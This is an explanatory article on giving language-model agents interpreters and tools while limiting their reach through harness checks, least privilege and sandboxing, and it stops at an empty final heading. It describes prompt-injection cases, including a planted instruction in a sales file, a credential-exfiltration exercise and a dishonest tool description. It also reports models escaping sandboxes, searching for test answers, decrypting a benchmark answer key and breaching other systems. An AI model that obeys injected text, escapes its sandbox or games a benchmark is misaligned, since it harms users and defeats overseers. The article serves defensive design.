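# Connecting language models to interpreters and tools while limiting what they can reach

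## How a model runs code and calls tools, and what can go wrong

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It can write a Python program that adds up a column of sales figures, but it can't run the program itself. For that it needs a harness, an ordinary program that sends the model text, reads the requests the model writes, and passes them to a computer that can act on them. A model and harness that work through a task in repeated steps are called an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and edit software, are two examples.

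Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a model plus a harness, because a model alone does not determine which actions it may take, where its long-term state is stored or how to recover from a failure. The harness greatly affects what the same model achieves. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a coding benchmark of 50 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because those scores represent only one and six tasks and the comparison did not control for computing power, but other comparisons they collect also suggest that the harness matters.

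The harness also affects how much harm a run can do. An agent with a command line and a network connection can repair a program or delete it, so designers have to limit its ability to do damage while still letting it make repairs.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a company's sales analyst asks an agent to read last quarter's sales file, use Python to work out which regions fell short, and post a summary to the issue tracker, a website where her colleagues list tasks and problems. The agent's harness gives the model two tools: an interpreter, which runs any Python code the model writes, and a tool that creates posts in the tracker.

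The harness first sends the model the analyst's request and a description of each tool, including its name, purpose and accepted inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never receives a tool's code, only its description and, later, its results.

The model then writes a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a named function or piece of code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows one from OpenAI's harness, containing the name of the tool (`shell`), a command that displays a file (`cat README.md`), the folder to run it in, and an identifier. In the sales case, the call would name the interpreter and include a dozen lines of Python that load the file and total the sales by region. At this stage the call is only text, and no file has been opened.

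Next the harness parses that text and checks it, if the developer has built a check. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mature harness turns the model's proposal into an explicit command, compares the command with the current permissions, and rejects it or returns it for revision if the two conflict. *Agentao* (Jin, 2026) presents a runtime built around the distinction between what a model proposes and what the host computer authorises, but claims no formal guarantee of safety. Newcomers may miss that the check is optional. The basic loop in Anthropic's documentation runs a call as soon as it receives one, so a developer who wants a check has to write it.

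A call that gets through goes to the backend, the system that runs the code. This might be a process on the analyst's laptop or a machine in a data centre. The backend starts Python, Python opens the file and prints the regional totals, and the harness wraps the printed text in a result that carries the call's identifier. If the code crashes, the harness returns the error message in the same way, with a flag marking it as an error, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes.

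The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The totals are now in the model's context, the text it works from, and the model writes a second tool call to post the summary. The loop ends when the model writes a reply without a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens.

Anthropic also offers tools that run on its own servers, including web search and a code interpreter. For these, it runs the same loop itself and sends the developer the finished results.

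### What sets the agent's reach

"The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it. The harness and backend determine a tool call's reach, which is everything the call can read, change or contact. Suppose the model writes a line of Python that opens the payroll file. If the interpreter runs as an ordinary process under the analyst's account, and her account can open payroll, the line works. If the same line runs in a sandbox (an environment whose limits on files, network and processes are enforced from outside the code) that contains only the sales file, it fails with a "no such file" error.

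Telling a model about a limit does not enforce it. Codex puts a message near the start of every conversation that describes the sandbox: which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access, and when to ask the user. This helps the model avoid pointless attempts, but Gertler and colleagues class such written guidance as context that the model can see, distinct from an enforced rule. The sandbox restricts the agent even without the message, and if there were no sandbox, the agent could ignore the message and exceed the limits.

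Bolin also notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. It doesn't cover tools from an MCP server, which is a program that offers tools to a model through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Those tools run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. An agent can therefore do anything that any of its tools allows. For example, even if its Python interpreter is well sandboxed, an agent can still delete other people's posts through a tracker tool if that tool allows it.

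Deployed products draw these boundaries in quite different places. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* covers three of the company's own, and OpenAI's Codex comes in a local and a remote form:

- claude.ai code execution runs the model's code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, away from the user's computer.
- Claude Code is a coding agent that works on a developer's own machine, with access to its files, command line and network.
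- Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's desktop, with access to a folder the user selects.
- Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own machine.
- Codex Cloud uses the same core harness but gives each task its own sandbox on a remote server.

### What the sales agent could damage

Suppose nobody limits the sales agent, so the interpreter runs with the analyst's full rights on her laptop and the tracker tool logs in as her. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder sort security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and denial of its use to people entitled to it. The agent could commit all three with ordinary code.

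It could leak information by reading any file her account can open (contracts, salary exports, saved passwords, keys to the company's cloud services) and sending the contents to an outside address. The summary it posts to the tracker could also leak information if it names customers and the prices they pay, and outside contractors can read the tracker.

Modification might be harder to notice. The agent could save a half-cleaned version of the data over the original sales file, and the error would carry into next quarter's figures. It could also close or rewrite her colleagues' posts. It could cause denial of use by deleting the folder, filling the disk, or flooding the tracker with thousands of duplicates until nobody can find anything in it.

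The cloud keys make the list open-ended, because they let the agent reach beyond one laptop to whatever they unlock. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage a run could cause if it went wrong. This agent's job is to read one file and write one post, but its blast radius could include the company's servers.

### Who or what might cause it

Anthropic traces such failures to three sources: misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model, and outside attackers.

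Misuse can be careless as well as malicious. The analyst might tell the agent to bypass a check that annoys her, or to run a clean-up command she doesn't understand.

Misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody requested. If the sales file is locked, for example, the model might look for a copy in a colleague's private folder. Anthropic reports several similar cases: Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. These are anecdotes without rates, but they support Anthropic's view that the problem won't simply shrink as models improve, because a more capable model makes fewer blunders but finds more ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. OpenAI reported a much more serious case from July 2026, when its models broke through isolation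 controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised other organisations' systems.

Outsiders can attack the harness or the backend with conventional methods. They can also use prompt injection, which means placing text where the model will read it to make the model follow their instructions. This works because the model receives everything as text, including the analyst's request and the contents of her file. Codex labels each item in a conversation with a role that indicates how much weight it should get, but the label doesn't prevent the model from following injected instructions.

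Suppose the sales file has a column for customer comments, and one comment contains an instruction for any AI system reading it to include the full customer list in its report. The Python code prints some rows, the harness adds them to the context, and the model may treat the comment as part of its task. If it does, the harness acts on the model's next output and posts the list with the analyst's rights, even though the attacker never touched her computer. Gertler and colleagues describe a reported vulnerability with the same structure. The code editor Cursor had access to a database through an MCP server, and text supplied by users passed through the same channel as trusted commands and could take effect with the agent's authority.

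Vetting a tool doesn't make the data it fetches safe. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to GitHub, the code-hosting site, that passes every malware check but still loads a project description containing an attacker's instructions.

### How likely a failure is, and how bad it could be

Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the potential damage has grown because companies give more access to more capable agents. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine.

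Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on a prompt-injection benchmark. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt as they went, the success rate rose to between 5% and 6%. A separate safeguard in Claude Code catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager actions before they happen. These are a developer's figures for its own products, and later models may well do better. But the 100-attempt rate matters more when an attacker can keep trying, and lowering either rate doesn't change what an attacker can do after succeeding.

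Capping the damage addresses that remaining part. It also requires less foresight, because a designer can work out what an agent could destroy mostly by listing what it can reach, whereas estimating how often it will fail means guessing what attackers will write next. The cap can also determine whether an agent is deployed at all. Anthropic notes that a company can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to the live system.

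Another advantage of limiting reach is that the limit works the same way whoever is to blame. When code tries to open a file, the operating system checks which process made the request and which file it is for, but has no information about the reason. It therefore refuses the same request whether it resulted from the careless analyst, the overeager model or the comment in the sales file.

Defences that work by judging intentions can fail when the user unknowingly enters a malicious instruction. In an exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences look for departures from what the user wants, and they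 had none to detect because the instruction came from the user.

Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped it, through a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach and an egress control that limits where the sandbox can connect and what requests it can send. Anthropic does not report repeating the 25 runs with those limits in place, so the conclusion rests on reasoning about how the limits work, not on a test. The reasoning is good at least for the file boundary, because an agent cannot send a secret that it cannot read.

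Inside the sandbox's boundary, it matters again whether the user, the model or an attacker is behind a harmful action. The sales agent has to be able to post to the tracker, so it can also post something harmful there. Gertler and colleagues point out more generally that a correctly isolated process can still destroy the contents of its own workspace. That is a failure of permissions, the rules on which actions an agent may take without asking, and it can happen even when the sandbox works as intended.

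### Confinement and least privilege

Computer scientists met most of this problem half a century ago. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. The service might do its job badly, which the customer can detect from the wrong answers, or it might leak the data to its owner, generally without any sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. Anthropic similarly observes that after a successful injection against an agent, the log contains only an authorised request that went through.

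Lampson's central idea was to treat confinement as a constraint imposed on a program while it runs, rather than a property of the program. This works well for agents because nobody needs to certify the Python a model has just written before it runs under confinement. Lampson accepted that some programs that work when unconfined will fail when confined.

The simplest rule he considered was total isolation, under which a confined program may call no other program. He rejected it as impractical, and it would also rule out the tracker post. He replaced it with a rule that any program a confined program calls must either be confined too or be trusted by the customer. For the sales agent, the company must therefore either restrict the MCP server behind the tracker tool or knowingly decide to trust it.

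Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argue for this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, now often called the blast radius. They also recommend fail-safe defaults, which means starting from no access and listing what to permit. Mistakes in such a list are easier to notice, because they usually block something legitimate and somebody complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed for years.

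For the sales agent, least privilege means roughly that the interpreter can read only the sales file, can write only to a scratch folder, and has no network connection, while the tracker tool can create posts in only one project. These limits prevent most of the damage listed earlier, but the agent could still leak data in the post itself. Lampson described a similar problem, in which a service hides a customer's data in the bill it sends, and noted that a suitably restricted bill format would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. A useful summary of regional sales needs much more room than that, so the post can't be restricted as tightly.

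## Choosing the tools and setting their inputs, outputs and limits

The sales agent has an interpreter for the analysis and a separate tool for the post. A developer could instead drop the interpreter and offer only narrow functions with fixed parameters, or offer only the interpreter and let the Python code contact the tracker itself. In 2025, Anthropic and Cloudflare, a network-services company, each described a combination in which the model writes a program that can reach the outside world only by calling a set of narrow functions.

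### Narrow functions

Suppose the harness offers a function called `get_sales_total`, which takes a region and a quarter. Before running a call, the harness can check that the region is one of the company's twelve and that the quarter exists. Because the developer wrote the function, they know everything a valid call can do, and no valid call can delete the sales file. But the model can use the function only for questions the developer foresaw. If the analyst wants to know whether a weak region lost one big customer or many small ones, somebody has to write another function.

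The model can request 24 totals, for twelve regions over two quarters, in one turn. If it has to see the totals before deciding which region to examine, it needs a second turn, and another for each further step that depends on earlier results. Very large batches can also be incomplete. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, found that Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out calls when a task needed more than about 70 at once, but made all 100 when it could write them as a program.

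Each function also uses tokens, the fragments of text that models read and developers pay for. Harnesses usually send every tool's description on every turn, so prompts grow roughly in proportion to the number of tools, as *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) reports. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, tool descriptions and results can take up more than 50,000 tokens before an agent reads the user's request.

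Tool results use many tokens because they pass through the model on their way to the next call. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) gives the example of an agent copying the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from Google Drive into a customer database. The model reads the transcript as the result of one call and writes it out again as the input to the next, which could add 50,000 tokens and introduce copying errors.

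### A general interpreter

With a Python interpreter, the model can write code for anything Python can do. One script can total every region, compare the quarters and list the customers behind each shortfall. An analysis that needs several turns with narrow functions may therefore need only one.

The harness can do only limited checks on a script before running it. It can scan for forbidden commands, but a script can assemble a file name while it runs, and no checker can predict what every possible program will do. The sandbox therefore has to provide most of the protection.

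In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with their usual tools, with a shell plus read-only file tools, and with a single tool that runs Python and shell code. The share of tasks solved differed by less than three percentage points between tool sets. The single tool cost 25% less than the cheapest alternative on computation tasks with Claude, and 20% less on software repairs with Codex. The other two cost differences were within the noise, including a 14% increase on repairs with Claude, which arose partly because the model had to write a Python script for every file edit. A narrow editing tool may therefore be worth keeping alongside an interpreter. The experiment measured only cost and success, with the agents' own sandboxes and approval prompts switched off.

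An interpreter alone is a poor choice for the sales agent. To create a post, the Python code would need a network connection and the tracker password, which would let it reach much more.

### Code that calls tools

In Anthropic's version of the combined design, the harness presents each MCP server as a folder and each of its tools as a code file. The model lists the folders, reads the files for the tools it needs, and writes a program that calls them. In the meeting example, the program passes the transcript straight from one service to the other, so the model never reads it. A program can also fetch a 10,000-row spreadsheet and print only five rows for the model.

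Cloudflare published its version, Varda and Pai's *Code Mode*, a few weeks earlier. It converts the tools' descriptions into TypeScript functions and gives the model one tool that runs TypeScript code. The code runs in a sandbox without internet access. When it calls a function, the call goes to the harness, which forwards it to the right MCP server. The model sees only what the program prints. Varda and Pai argue that models use tools better this way than through ordinary tool calling because their training data contains a vast amount of real code but only contrived examples of tool calls.

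This arrangement restores some of the checking. The harness receives each function call with its actual arguments and can inspect it as it would a narrow call, but only while the program is running. If a program tries to create five posts and the harness refuses the fourth, the first three already exist. The arrangement also depends on the sandbox having no other way out. Cloudflare's design blocks the sandbox's network access, while in Anthropic's post, whoever builds the system is responsible for the sandbox, resource limits and monitoring.

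Both companies advertise large savings. Anthropic says its approach cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000 in its example, a saving of 98.7%, but describes no benchmark behind the figure. Varda and Pai gave no token count. Carey's 2026 follow-up, also titled *Code Mode*, describes a server that covers more than 2,500 operations of Cloudflare's own service with two tools, one for searching the operations and one for running code. Describing the two tools takes about 1,000 tokens, while describing every operation separately would take 1.17 million. No developer would load that much text, since it exceeds the context window (the most text a model can take in at once) of even the most advanced models.

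Later tests on whole tasks found smaller but still large savings. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) reports 53% less token overhead on identical tasks. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) tested three openly available models on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. Code used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than ordinary calls. The success rate rose with code from 86% to 99% for one model and from 36% to 56% for another, while the third model's small gain could have been due to chance. When Rai raised the number of tools to 2,000, the tool descriptions alone exceeded the context window and ordinary calling failed all ten tasks, while code completed nine. The simulated tools responded instantly, so the results are of little use for predicting delays with real services.

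Rai also found that success depends heavily on how a tool's output is described. In one version, the descriptions said only that the functions returned a dictionary or a list. Describing the fields inside raised success by 23 percentage points for one model and 40 for another. Without that information, both models did worse with code than with ordinary calls, probably because a model writing a whole program has to know the field names in advance, while a model making separate calls sees each result before using it.

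The evidence on quality is more mixed. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared writing code with making ordinary tool calls on ten real MCP servers. Code reduced dozens of turns to one or two at similar quality, but it did worse on some tasks involving three servers, typically because the program left out a branch that a step-by-step agent could have added later. Ordinary calls also suited open-ended work such as judging which articles are relevant. The models tested, GPT-4o and two forms of GPT-4.1, were old by 2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

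Patel and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them more recent, on 309 function-calling tasks, and 11 did at least as well with code. The other three lost 20 to 27 points, mostly because they wrote line breaks in a form that made their scripts fail. One of them, GPT-5.4-mini, dates from March 2026, so a developer can't assume that a recent model will do as well with code. The functions only returned their inputs, so the test measured whether the models wrote the right calls, not how they handled real results. Cloudflare still labels its code package experimental and advises caution in production.

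The sales agent has little to gain from the combined design. Its two tool descriptions take a few hundred tokens, and the interpreter already keeps most of the raw rows out of the model's context. The model has to read the totals before it can write a useful summary, so the analysis and the post belong in separate turns anyway. Because the tracker tool stays outside the interpreter, the harness also receives the one action that affects other people as a short request, with a title and a body, before the action runs. The company should reconsider the combined design if the agent ever needs dozens of tools.

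### The permissions behind a tool

Suppose the company moves its sales records into a database and gives the agent a tool called `query_sales`, with the description "Reads sales data". The tool passes SQL queries to the database. If it logs in with an account that can write, a query to delete last quarter's rows will succeed despite the description. The database would reject the same query from a read-only account. Checking the query's wording is less reliable, because in many databases a query that looks like a read can call a stored function that changes data.

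Read-only access can still be too broad, since an account that can read every table can read payroll. A database administrator can instead create a view that shows only regions, dates and amounts. That view would also leave out the customer comments, which the agent doesn't need for regional totals and which could contain an attacker's instructions.

The length of a tool's description is a poor guide to what the tool can reach. The description of Carey's server takes up only 1,000 tokens, but the server gives an agent access to every operation in Cloudflare's service, including changes to customers' firewalls. The access token, a credential that the user restricts to chosen permissions when connecting, limits what the agent can do.

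A tool's description can also be dishonest. Rai tested a design in which a second model chooses the tools the agent sees, and planted one tool whose description claimed that every task required it. The second model selected it in all 39 tasks. Rai concludes that such a choice should never count as authorisation. Offering fewer tools did seem to help when the attack came through a tool's results. Injected instructions succeeded in about 15% of runs with all the tools available and in none of 108 runs with two or three, mainly because the agent could no longer call the functions the attacker needed. This is weak evidence because it covers only six tasks and one agent, but removing a function should stop any agent from calling it.

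### Where an MCP server runs and who can change it

When a company approves a tool, it approves the code as it stands that day. If the MCP server runs locally, the company can read its code and pin its version, so no update takes effect until the company approves it. The operator of a remote server, however, can change its behaviour at any time after approval. Anthropic continually reviews the servers in its directory and advises users to treat any others as untrusted and try them on fake data first.

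A local server is easier to audit outside a virtual machine, but it may have more access to the user's computer there. Claude Cowork originally ran local servers inside its virtual machine. Anthropic moved them out because they were hard to audit there, updates to the machine broke them, and some needed to work with databases or other programs on the user's computer. The virtual machine no longer limits what they can reach. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and leaves administrators to decide which to allow.

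Where a connection starts also affects whether the customer can block it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* distinguishes executor MCPs, which connect from the customer's environment, from remote MCPs, which connect from OpenAI's service. The customer's network rules can block an executor connection, but closing the sandbox's network doesn't stop a remote connection because it doesn't pass through the customer's environment. An executor connection may still lead to a server that another company operates and can change, so a developer needs to check who controls the server's code as well as whose network carries the traffic.

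The tracker's vendor might offer a hosted MCP server with functions for editing and deleting posts, which the sales agent doesn't need. The company can instead write its own small server with a single function, pin its version, and run it outside the sandbox.

### Hostile text from a trusted tool

Pinning a server keeps its code from changing but doesn't control the data it returns, so even a tracker search tool with no malicious code could pass on an attacker's instructions. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic routes tool calls through proxies that can inspect results before the model reads them. A small, fast model can do the inspection, though it adds delay and will miss some attacks.

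A developer can also reduce how much outside text the tools return to the model. For example, the tool that creates posts can return just the new post's number. The interpreter's output is harder to restrict, because the model needs to see what its code prints.

Error messages can also contain outside text. If a script tries to convert a customer comment into a number, Python's error message includes the comment. Felendler and colleagues showed that instructions in an error message could change the next program an agent wrote, so the harness should treat error messages as untrusted, like any other output.

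### Limits on a single run

Code can cause trouble without leaving its sandbox. Suppose the model writes a loop that should stop after the last row of the sales file, but a mistake keeps it on the first row forever. The harness returns a result only when the program ends, so the model receives nothing and can't correct the mistake, and the program keeps a processor busy until someone stops it.

A time limit can stop a program that never finishes if it measures clock time and ends everything the program started. A limit on processor time isn't enough, because a program that waits forever for a reply uses almost none. If the harness only stops waiting, the program keeps running in the background. Yang and colleagues put each agent run in a new process group, a set of processes that the operating system can kill together. When time ran out, their harness killed the group and recorded the run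 as a failure.

A stray print command inside a loop can produce a gigabyte of text. If the harness collects all of it before passing it on, the harness may run out of memory, because it runs outside the sandbox and the sandbox's memory limit doesn't cover it. If it has enough memory, the text is still too long for the model. At four characters per token, a gigabyte is roughly 250 million tokens, hundreds of times more than a model can read. The model's provider would reject the request and the task would stop. Even one megabyte would take about 250,000 tokens, and the harness would send them again on every later turn.

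The harness should therefore shorten the output as it arrives, keeping the beginning and the end and counting what it discards. The end matters because Python prints its error messages last. The harness also has to keep reading after it has enough output, or the program will stall once the channel between them fills up. It should include the amount missing in the result, so that the model doesn't treat a partial table as complete.

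Memory, processes and disk need limits for similar reasons. A table of data can take up several times more space in memory than on disk, and a program that exhausts the machine's memory can crash other people's programs. The limit on processes can't be too strict, because Linux counts threads (parallel strands of work within a program) towards it and common numerical libraries start several.

A model that receives only the word "killed" may well run the same script again, so the result should indicate whether the code failed, hit a particular limit, or never ran because the harness refused it. The harness should also cap repeated failures. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* describes loops of failed calls that quickly fill the context and recommends detecting them. In a setup with 2,000 tools, Rai tested an agent that could keep requesting more tools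 without limit. It averaged 223 seconds per task and completed four of ten tasks. With a different fallback and a cap of two requests, it averaged 16 seconds and completed nine.

### Whether anything survives to the next call

A persistent session keeps the interpreter running between calls, so the sales data stays loaded and the next script can start from the previous one's results. Yang and colleagues relied on this and say that the savings from their single tool would collapse without it. But mistakes persist too. If a script drops half the rows and then crashes, the next one may work on the damaged table without warning.

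Varda and Pai create a fresh sandbox for every piece of code, which is practical because their sandboxes start in a few milliseconds. Each script then has to load its own data, but nobody has to work out what earlier scripts left behind. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* instead describes code that saves intermediate results to files for later scripts to read.

Anthropic also suggests letting agents save working functions for future tasks. But files kept after a task can carry an attacker's text into the next one, and Anthropic warns elsewhere that a saved injection returns every time the agent starts. The sales agent needs no memory from one quarter to the next, so it can use a fresh Python process for each call and a scratch folder that the backend deletes when the task ends. Reloading one sales file takes little time, although starting a sandbox adds some delay.

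### The sales agent's tools and limits

The harness gives the model these two definitions:

```json
{
  "name": "run_python",
  "description": "Runs Python 3 without network access. Sales data: /data/sales.csv (region, date, customer, amount, comment). Files in /scratch last until the task ends; variables do not. Returns status, output, error and omitted_characters. Shows at most 16,000 characters, so print summaries, not whole tables.",
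  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "code": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 20000}
    },
    "required": ["code"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

```json
{
  "name": "create_post",
  "description": "Creates one post in the Regional Sales project. Leave out customer names and prices. Returns status and post_number.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
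    "properties": {
      "title": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 120},
      "body": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 2000}
    },
    "required": ["title", "body"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The second tool has no project parameter. The company's server fills in the project, and the tracker account it uses can do nothing except create posts in that project. The harness can enforce the length limits, which restrict how much data one post could leak. The request to leave out customer names is only guidance to the model.

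The values below are starting points for a sales file of about 50 megabytes. The company should adjust them after watching some real runs.

| Limit for `run_python` | Value | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | 60 seconds | The backend kills every process in the run and the status is "timeout" |
| Memory | 2 gigabytes for all processes together | The backend kills the run and the status is "out of memory" |
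| Processes and threads | 64 | The system refuses to start more and Python reports an error |
| Disk | 500 megabytes in the scratch folder | The write fails and Python reports an error |
| Output, including errors | First 4,000 and last 12,000 characters | The harness drops the middle and reports its length |
| Calls per task | 20 | The harness refuses further calls and tells the model why |

The harness allows one post per task. If the tracker doesn't reply within ten seconds, the post may or may not exist. The status then has to be "unknown", because "failed" might lead the model to try again and create a duplicate. To make retries safe, the harness attaches the same identifier to every attempt within a task, and the company's server ignores any attempt whose identifier it has already used.

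## Choosing how to isolate the code

The options for enforcing the limits on `run_python` range from a restricted language runtime to a complete virtual machine. They differ in how much of the host computer the Python code could reach if it got past its limits. Opening a file is a good way to compare them, because almost every program does it and each kind of isolation handles it in a different place.

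### How a program opens a file

Suppose the sales agent's script contains `open("/data/sales.csv")`. Python can't read the disk itself, so it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the disk, memory and other devices. The processor switches from running Python's code to the kernel's. The kernel follows the path folder by folder, checks whether the process's user may read the file, and returns a number that Python uses for later reads.

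The script's request for the payroll file takes the same route as its request for the sales file, so isolation has to block the first and allow the second.

Isolation also has to protect against flaws in the kernel. Linux offers programs several hundred system calls, and a bug in any of them may let a program take over the kernel and everything it protects. Stronger kinds of isolation work mostly by reducing how much of the host's kernel the untrusted code can use.

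### Language-level runtimes

Restricting Python from within can prevent accidents, but it won't reliably stop hostile code. A developer can remove `open` from the functions available to a script, so that a script that tries to call it fails before making a system call. But the interpreter that enforces this limit shares a process and memory with the script, and Python's objects are so closely linked that code can often find another way to a removed function. Python once included a restricted mode called `rexec`. Python's developers disabled it in version 2.3 because of security holes they couldn't readily fix, and later deleted it.

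WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs, is a better basis for isolation because its instructions can't make system calls. A WebAssembly program can use only its own block of memory and the functions that its runtime supplies. To open a file through WASI, a standard set of such functions, the program passes the runtime a path and a folder handle that it received at the start. The runtime checks that the path stays inside that folder before making the system call. The sales program has no handle to a folder containing payroll, so it can't make a valid request for that file.

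The runtime enforces these limits as an ordinary process on the host, without special hardware, so a flaw in the runtime could expose everything that process can reach. Existing code is also harder to run in WebAssembly, because somebody has to compile Python and every library containing C code to it first. The Pyodide project has done this for pandas and other common data libraries, but scripts that start other programs generally won't work. Cloudflare's Code Mode similarly runs each program in a JavaScript engine that supplies no functions for opening the host's files.

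*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a prototype that avoids the recompiling. It starts a small version of Linux in v86, an emulator that imitates a PC's processor and runs as WebAssembly. Ordinary programs run on that Linux, and its kernel handles their system calls. The user needs only Node.js, a common JavaScript runtime. But emulation is much slower than using a real processor, and many scientific Python packages no longer publish builds for the 32-bit processor that v86 imitates.

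### Process sandboxes on macOS and Linux

A process sandbox runs the program on the host, but the host's kernel applies extra rules to the program's system calls. macOS comes with a process sandbox called Seatbelt. The harness writes a profile listing what a command may do and starts the command under that profile. When the script tries to open payroll, which the profile doesn't allow, the kernel returns a permission error. Willison (2025) called `sandbox-exec`, the program that applies the profiles, "grossly under-documented".

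Linux has several mechanisms that act at different points in the same system call:

- bubblewrap starts a command with its own view of the file system, assembled from folders the harness chooses. If payroll isn't among them, the kernel can't find it and returns "no such file".
- Landlock lets a process give the kernel a list of folders it may use, which neither the process nor any program it starts can later extend. The kernel finds payroll but refuses to open it.
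- seccomp filters system calls by their number and simple arguments. It can block network connections, but it can't distinguish payroll from the sales file because the filter receives only the memory address of the path.

OpenAI's Codex originally used Landlock among its restrictions. According to a February 2026 note in *linux-sandbox*, the code for Codex's Linux sandbox, bubblewrap gives a more uniform way to make some folders writable while keeping others read-only. Landlock's rules only add permissions, so making a project folder writable also makes everything inside it writable. With bubblewrap, the harness can make the project folder writable and then lay a read-only copy of its settings folder over the original. Codex now uses bubblewrap for files and seccomp for the network, and keeps Landlock as a backup.

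Claude Code also uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. In both products the limits apply to every process that a command starts, so a script can't escape them by launching another program.

Process sandboxes need no special hardware, and the code inside them can use whatever is already installed on the host. But the code shares the host's kernel and makes most of its system calls directly to it, so a single kernel flaw could defeat the sandbox.

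Compatibility problems come mostly from the sandbox's requirements. bubblewrap usually depends on user namespaces, a Linux feature that lets ordinary users create isolated views of the system. Some distributions restrict this feature because it exposes more of the kernel to attack. On Ubuntu 24.04, Codex may need an extra security profile before bubblewrap will work, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Claude Code has a mode for running its Linux sandbox inside a Docker container, but Anthropic warns that this mode considerably weakens security and should be used only where something else provides isolation. Some tools also have to run outside the sandbox.

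### A process sandbox on Windows

Windows has no single mechanism that does the same job. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the OpenAI engineer Wiesen describes three mechanisms that the company considered and rejected.

AppContainer suits applications whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may run any shell, compiler or package manager. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated Codex from the user's files and tools, and it isn't available on Windows Home. Integrity levels prevent less-trusted processes from writing to more-trusted files. To use them, OpenAI would have had to mark the user's project folder as less trusted, which would have let every low-trust process on the computer write to it.

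OpenAI built Codex's Windows sandbox around restricted tokens. Windows gives each process a token that records the identities the process acts for, and gives each file a list of what different identities may do with it. Codex creates an identity that belongs to no real user, grants it write access to the project folder, and starts commands with a write-restricted token that includes that identity.

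When a command opens a file for writing, Windows checks that the process's user has permission to write and that at least one identity on the token's restricted list does too. A file in the project folder passes both checks. The developer's other files normally fail the second, but the list includes the built-in identity "Everyone", so a file that anybody on the computer can change would pass. Opening a file for reading requires only the first check.

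The Windows kernel makes these checks without special hardware, but the setup is complicated. It needs an administrator's permission and creates two user accounts to run the commands. Windows normally prevents one user from reading another's profile folder, so the setup must also give these accounts access to the developer's folder. Changing the permissions on a large project can be slow, while on macOS Codex only has to generate a different sandbox profile.

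### Containers and gVisor

An ordinary container uses many of the same Linux features as a bubblewrap sandbox. It usually comes with its own system files and programs, packed into an image, instead of using the host's. When the script opens `/data/sales.csv`, the host's kernel looks for that path among the container's files. It finds the sales file because the backend put it there, but the container has no payroll file.

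Containers can run almost any Linux program and don't require virtualisation hardware, though on a Mac or Windows computer they usually run inside a Linux virtual machine. Somebody has to build an image with everything the program needs. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, which enforces their limits, so a container protects against a flaw in that kernel no better than a well-configured process sandbox does.

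gVisor puts a second kernel in between. Its main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux. When the script tries to open the sales file, gVisor diverts the system call to the Sentry, which follows the path and checks permissions in its own code. If the file is stored on the host, the Sentry opens it through a folder handle it received when the container started, or asks a helper process to do so. When the script asks for payroll, the Sentry finds nothing at that path and returns an error, so the host's kernel never has to look for the file.

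The Sentry runs under a seccomp filter that allows only a limited set of system calls. To reach the host, an attacker would generally have to take over the Sentry and then exploit a flaw in the host's kernel using the calls the filter allows. The container still shares the host's hardware and, indirectly, its kernel.

gVisor works on ordinary Linux servers without virtualisation support, which is useful on rented cloud machines that don't provide it. It doesn't reproduce every feature of Linux, so some programs fail, and programs that make many system calls run more slowly.

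### Virtual machines, small and large

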